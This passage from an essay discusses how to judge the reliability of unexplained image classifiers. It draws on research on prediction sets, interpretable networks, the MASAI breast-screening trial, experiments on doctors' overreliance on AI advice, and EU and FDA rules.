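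The guarantee applies only to the average over all images. Suppose 80 per cent of the images are easy and their prediction sets contain the correct label 97.5 per cent of the time. The sets for the other 20 per cent could contain it as little as 60 per cent of the time, and the average would still be 90 per cent. A hospital could therefore meet its overall target even if the sets often missed the correct label for one group of patients.

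The counting argument also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the calibration images could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new scanner can break this condition. The method doesn't prevent a failure like the one at Stanford, where a fixed threshold missed nearly all the oedema cases, because its own threshold is also fixed from old images.

### Disagreement between two networks

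In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate a network's error rate without labelling the test images. They trained two networks of the same design on the same training images, with different randomness in each run. The share of test images that the two networks labelled differently was close to the error rate of either one.

The calibration of ensembles explains why the rate at which two training runs disagree can match the error rate of a single run. Suppose that, for each image in a group, 80 per cent of training runs would answer "cat" and 20 per cent "dog". Two runs disagree on such an image with a probability of 0.8×0.2 + 0.2×0.8 = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 per cent of these images are cats and 20 per cent are dogs. A single run is wrong if it answers "cat" for a dog or "dog" for a cat, which also has a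 probability of 0.8×0.2 + 0.2×0.8 = 0.32.

Now suppose that under new conditions only half of the images in this group are cats. The disagreement is still 0.32, but the error rate is 0.8×0.5 + 0.2×0.5 = 0.5. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that this is a problem in practice because an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases. The estimate may therefore fail when the error rate is high enough to matter. Checking the calibration on the new images would require labels, which the method is meant to avoid.

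### Accuracy on old and new images

A network's accuracy on familiar test images often predicts how it will compare with other networks on new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between the two accuracies for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and photographs of wild animals. The correlation held across different designs, amounts of training data and training times.

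To use this relationship, an engineer measures the accuracy of several networks on labelled images from both the old and new conditions and fits a line. If networks with 70 and 80 per cent accuracy on the old images reach 50 and 62 per cent on the new ones, the line predicts 56 per cent for a network with 75 per cent on the old images. The drop in accuracy differs for each shift, so the engineer needs some labels from the new conditions. The line saves labelling only when there are further networks to assess.

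The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. It also doesn't distinguish between networks that have the same accuracy on the old images, such as the 50 ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained. In the pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues, the correlation reversed when the hospital became a stronger shortcut.

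### Errors that give no warning

Errors are hardest to predict when the network represents an image much like a typical example of the wrong class. In the earlier example of the photographer's tag, a car with a tag got a probability of 0.881 for "horse", while a horse without a tag got 0.622. A system that abstained below 0.7 would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. Temperature scaling would not change the order of the two probabilities.

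Training more networks helps predict errors only if the networks make different mistakes. If every horse picture in the training set has a tag, all the networks may learn to use it, and they will then all classify a car with the tag as a horse. An ensemble would be confident in this wrong answer, and the low disagreement between two networks would suggest a low error rate. Shin and Kim acknowledge a similar limit for CANARY, which cannot detect an error when the activations are typical of the wrong class.

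Error rates can also change without any change in the images. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, the same X-rays produce the same activations and probabilities, but some of the old answers are now wrong. Any method that uses only unlabelled X-rays and the network's responses must give the same estimate of the error rate under both definitions, so the hospital can only discover the new errors by having doctors relabel some of the X-rays.

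## When relying on an unexplained classifier is justified

A hospital that can't explain its X-ray classifier or predict all of its errors still has to decide whether to use it. People often discuss this decision as a matter of trust, which Durán and Pozzi (2025) distinguish from reliance in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. We rely on a car to start and are disappointed if it doesn't, but we trust a doctor to care about our health as well as to be competent, and may feel betrayed by one who doesn't. Many philosophers think it makes no sense to trust a program in this fuller way, because it has no goodwill and can't take responsibility.

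People can also trust someone or something without good evidence. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification and whose patients very likely trusted her. A survey showing that doctors trust a classifier is therefore no evidence that they should rely on it. Doctors need reasons to expect the classifier to work well enough for the task.

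### Reliability without insight

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that such reasons need not include understanding the steps. They wrote about computer simulations, which also involve far more calculations than anyone could check. In their terms, a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps that justify its result. An engineer has access to every multiplication in ResNet-50 but could never survey them all.

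Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup today makes another good cup likely tomorrow, and the owner does not have to know how the machine works.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement because scientists have to defend their methods, and they list four sources of evidence for reliability. The table applies each source to convolutional networks and separates verification from validation, which Durán and Formanek treat together.

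| Evidence | In a simulation | In a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves its equations correctly | The program computes activations and gradients correctly, but no equation defines pneumonia |
| Validation | Results match measurements | Labels are correct on new images from the place of use |
| Robustness analysis | Models built in different ways agree | Networks agree, but may share a shortcut if they trained on the same images |
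| Track record | Similar methods worked before | Similar networks worked before, perhaps with other scanners and patients |
| Expert knowledge | Experts choose the assumptions | Experts choose the images and labels, but not what the filters detect |

Most of these sources provide weaker evidence of reliability for a network than for a simulation. In Durán and Formanek's example of robustness, two epidemic models predicted nearly the same timing for an outbreak in Italy. One simulated individuals and the other whole populations, so they were unlikely to share a mistake. Agreement between two ResNet-50s that differ only in their random seeds provides much less independent evidence. The case for relying on an image classifier therefore depends mostly on validation.

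The general argument for relying on an unexplained classifier is still sound. Doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence of its effects. The difficulty is deciding what counts as good evidence for a classifier.

### Why a high score may not be enough

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a convolutional network that seemed to recognise criminals by their faces. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

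Durán argues that nobody should believe that a person is a criminal because this network classifies them as one, whatever its score. Reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and on criticism from other researchers, and no accepted theory connects the shape of a mouth with crime. The photographs of convicted people also came from the police and the others from the internet, so the network could use differences between the sources, as the COVID-19 classifiers did. Shuffling the labels cannot detect such a shortcut, because it also breaks the connection between source and label.

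Durán's requirement for outside criticism works better for drug suggestions than for labels on individual X-rays. He describes a program that suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned of infections in some patients, and the team behind the suggestion advised caution for those groups. A drug suggestion can go through years of such scrutiny before most patients take the drug. A label on one patient's X-ray may lead to treatment the same day, so critics have to examine the classifier as a whole beforehand.

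A classifier's reliability also depends on where it is measured. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that justification depends on reliability in actual use, which is often lower than on curated test images. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that comparisons at different levels can give different results. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 97 per cent of clinic patients and 77 per cent of ward patients, and a tenth of all patients are on wards, so its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. A doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time in both places is less reliable than the classifier overall but more reliable on the wards.

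Computational reliabilism has no rule for choosing between these levels. A sensible policy is to use the narrowest group with enough labelled cases for a good estimate, but rare groups may never have enough. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge the related problem that a system can count as reliable overall even after it has misclassified a patient with cancer as healthy.

### What kind of transparency would help?

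Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to treating a program purely as a device that gives good results. Scientists also want to explain what they find and to detect faults, and both are easier if they can see how a result came about. Creel divides transparency into three forms:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs.
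- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

A network can have one form of transparency without having another. Engineers can trace every activation in a deep network without knowing the rules it has learned, so Creel concludes that such networks lack functional transparency. The hand-written curve detectors in InceptionV1 provided functional transparency for only a small part of that network.

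Run transparency can be useful even when the learned rules remain unknown. For example, padding stripes helped one network recognise aeroplanes, and someone could have noticed the stripes by looking at the images that actually entered the network.

One of Creel's examples also supports the reliabilist side. Cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages and uncovered coding errors that nobody had noticed. They first learned that something was wrong by comparing the outputs, not by reading the code. Creel gives good reasons to look for whichever form of transparency would reveal a likely fault, but those reasons don't show that relying on a well-tested system without it is unjustified.

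### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. If an explanation always agreed with a black-box model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where.

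The first step is too strong, because a summary can leave out most of a calculation and still be true. One example is the statement that filter A in the small network responded to an edge. But Rudin is right that a user needs some way to check a summary, and heatmaps often don't provide one.

Rudin's other main claim is that interpretable models are often just as accurate as black-box models. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. This is strong evidence for data whose inputs each have a meaning, but individual pixels don't, so the claim needs a separate test for image classifiers.

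Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, that anyone deploying a black box must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This would effectively ban black boxes in most cases, because it is very hard to prove that no such model exists. Rudin's weaker alternative, requiring companies to report how well interpretable methods performed, would be much easier to follow.

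### A network that compares parts of images

Rudin's group also built an interpretable image classifier. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2019) and trained it to identify 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7×7 grid, with a list of 128 numbers at each position.
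2. The network compares each position with 2,000 stored lists called prototypes, ten for each species.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity at the best-matching position.
4. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

The similarity depends on the squared distance d² between the two lists:

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001))

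A d² of 0 gives 9.21, a d² of 0.1 gives 2.40 and a d² of 1 gives 0.69. During training, the program repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a training photograph of the same species. Each prototype therefore corresponds to a patch of a real photograph, and the network can show its reasons as pairs of patches, such as the beaks of two birds.

### A network that names concepts first

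Pang Wei Koh and colleagues took another approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their network first estimates 112 properties that people had labelled in the bird photographs, such as wing colour and beak shape. A final layer then predicts the species from these estimates alone.

Suppose the score for one species is 2 × (yellow breast) + 1 × (black wing) − 3 × (red crown), and the estimates for these features are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.3. If a birdwatcher sees that the crown is red and changes the last estimate to 1, the score falls to −0.4. The birdwatcher couldn't correct an ordinary network's mistake this way.

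The table compares both designs with ordinary networks on the same 200 species. The two studies prepared the photographs differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Design | Underlying network | Ordinary accuracy | Interpretable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Prototypes | ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| Prototypes | DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
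| Concepts, both parts trained together | Inception v3 | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Concepts, parts trained separately | Inception v3 | 82.5% | 76.0% |

The loss in accuracy is often small, which supports Rudin. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the concept network was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one. But people have to label every concept in the training images, and the network can only use concepts that someone thought to list.

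### Do the stated reasons match the calculation?

In both designs, the final step is easy to read and determines the label, but the earlier convolutional layers are as hard to explain as before. ProtoPNet can show that it matched two patches but not which property made them similar.

The similarity a network computes can differ from the similarity people see, though people tend to assume the two match. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues changed photographs imperceptibly so that a prototype of a bird's head matched a different part of the bird. Ordinary JPEG compression, which people hardly notice, also changed the similarity scores. In the HIVE experiments, people's ratings of how similar two patches were often differed from the network's. The patches may also mislead because each position in ResNet-34's final grid can depend on the whole photograph, not just on the marked area.

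Concept networks can pass on information that has nothing to do with the named concept. If the concept predictor and the final layer are trained together, the predictor might estimate "black wing" at 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for another, and the final layer can use the difference even though both birds have black wings. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their network had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to separate odd digits from even ones in images that contained neither. The correct concept values were always 0, yet the network did clearly better than chance.

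Training the parts separately, with the final layer learning from true yes-or-no values, prevents that layer from learning to use such differences. This version has 76.0 per cent accuracy in the table, so some of the better version's accuracy may come from leakage. The trade-off that Rudin calls a myth may therefore be real for images, at least when the stated reasons have to be the actual ones.

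Prototype networks could still help to find shortcuts. A prototype showing the metal token from a chest X-ray would be easy to spot, though slight differences in compression across the whole image would be harder to notice.

### What the breast-screening trial tested

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that thorough validation protects patients better than current explanations do. The best test of this idea so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (HealthDay, 2026).

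Femtech Insider reports that the system was ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. In 2019, Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues described an earlier version as combining deep convolutional networks with other image-analysis methods. According to Lund University, Transpara marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The marks show where a finding is but do not explain how the hidden layers found it.

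*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
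| Sensitivity (share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial found 29 per cent more cancers at screening and 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists (ICT&Health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

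The press release on ecancer presents the main result as a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses. The difference, about 82 interval cancers compared with 93, could easily be due to chance, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it did. The safe conclusion is that AI-supported screening missed at most slightly more of these cancers, with far less work.

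The benefit of the higher sensitivity is also uncertain. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and these also raise the sensitivity.

Even with these limits, MASAI is much better evidence than accuracy on a stored set of images, because it measured what happened to women when radiologists used the system, including any effects of following its bad advice. It also shows that a hospital can have good grounds for relying on a network whose hidden layers nobody has explained.

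Those grounds apply to the whole arrangement, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and don't justify relying on Transpara alone. The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. A later version of Transpara may behave differently, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls the difficulty of knowing what an update has changed "update opacity". A hospital elsewhere could reasonably start with MASAI's procedure, but it should compare the results with those of its own radiologists before reducing the number of readings.

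### When the advice is wrong

A radiologist can catch a network's errors only by disagreeing with it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists do this by having 27 of them rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately showed a wrong rating for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the experiment.

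| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. This does not contradict MASAI, which measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice. If wrong advice is rare, a system can help overall even though doctors miss most of its mistakes. But the experiment undermines the common assumption that a human reader makes a poor classifier safe.

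Explanations might help doctors notice bad advice from a model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with breathing failure. Some predictions shown to the clinicians came from an ordinary model, and others were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without any advice, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate.

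| Model | Change in accuracy without a heatmap | Change with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice, even though some of them highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Based on the results without heatmaps, the harm would outweigh the benefit if more than about a fifth of the advice came from a biased model.

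Some explanations may make people more likely to agree with the network, largely regardless of whether it is right. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 doctors advice about chest X-rays. When the advice was correct, doctors who saw a box around the relevant area were right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw a comparison with example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Doctors accepted the advice faster when they saw a box. The comparison with examples, which resembles ProtoPNet's explanations, also did little to protect doctors from errors. The review *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

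In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to critics such as Ghassemi and colleagues that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. This is a fair point, because scanners, patients and software keep changing after a trial ends. But the experiments give little reason to think that showing today's explanations to a busy doctor restores control. Explanations may be more useful to engineers, who have time to test them, as Pomerleau did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting.

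Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine matters to the extent that it prevents people from ensuring that a model works for new patients or from making good decisions with it. On this view, an explanation is worth requiring only if it helps with one of these, and researchers can measure whether it does.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements through an amending regulation, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. The Slovenian regulator AKOS states that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus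 for AI approved*, the delay is partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need.

Three articles of the Act bear directly on explanation:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state its accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain its output.
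- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stop it. They must be able to understand its limitations and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much.
- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires an account of the hidden layers. A manufacturer could satisfy much of Article 13 with good test results and clear instructions. Article 14 comes closest to addressing the problem that Dratsch and colleagues found, but telling radiologists about overreliance does not show that they can avoid it.

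Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so a woman whose mammogram received a risk score from a medical device would normally have no right to an explanation under it. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the article will probably have little practical effect before the Annex III rules apply in December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A list of ResNet-50's multiplications would therefore not be enough. The court asked for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, which goes further than the AI Act and is hard to provide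 for a deep network. But the right does not normally apply when a radiologist makes the decision.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image classifiers as devices and bases its decisions on evidence that they are safe and effective. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA has cleared or approved use black-box models. The article warns against requiring explanations, because current methods would add them after the fact.

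The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a mammogram classifier is still regulated as a device even if it provides clear explanations for its results.

In its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe a model's design, training data and performance, including performance in different patient groups. The draft includes an example model card, a short summary of these facts for users. The requested description is close to the training recipe that Lillicrap and Kording consider the best explanation of a network, but adds test results. The draft is not binding, and the final version is on the lower-priority B-list of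 the FDA's planned guidance.

Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future changes in advance, along with how it will test them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application for each one. A company that retrains a classifier under such a plan has to show that the new version meets the agreed performance targets, but does not have to explain what changed in the hidden layers.
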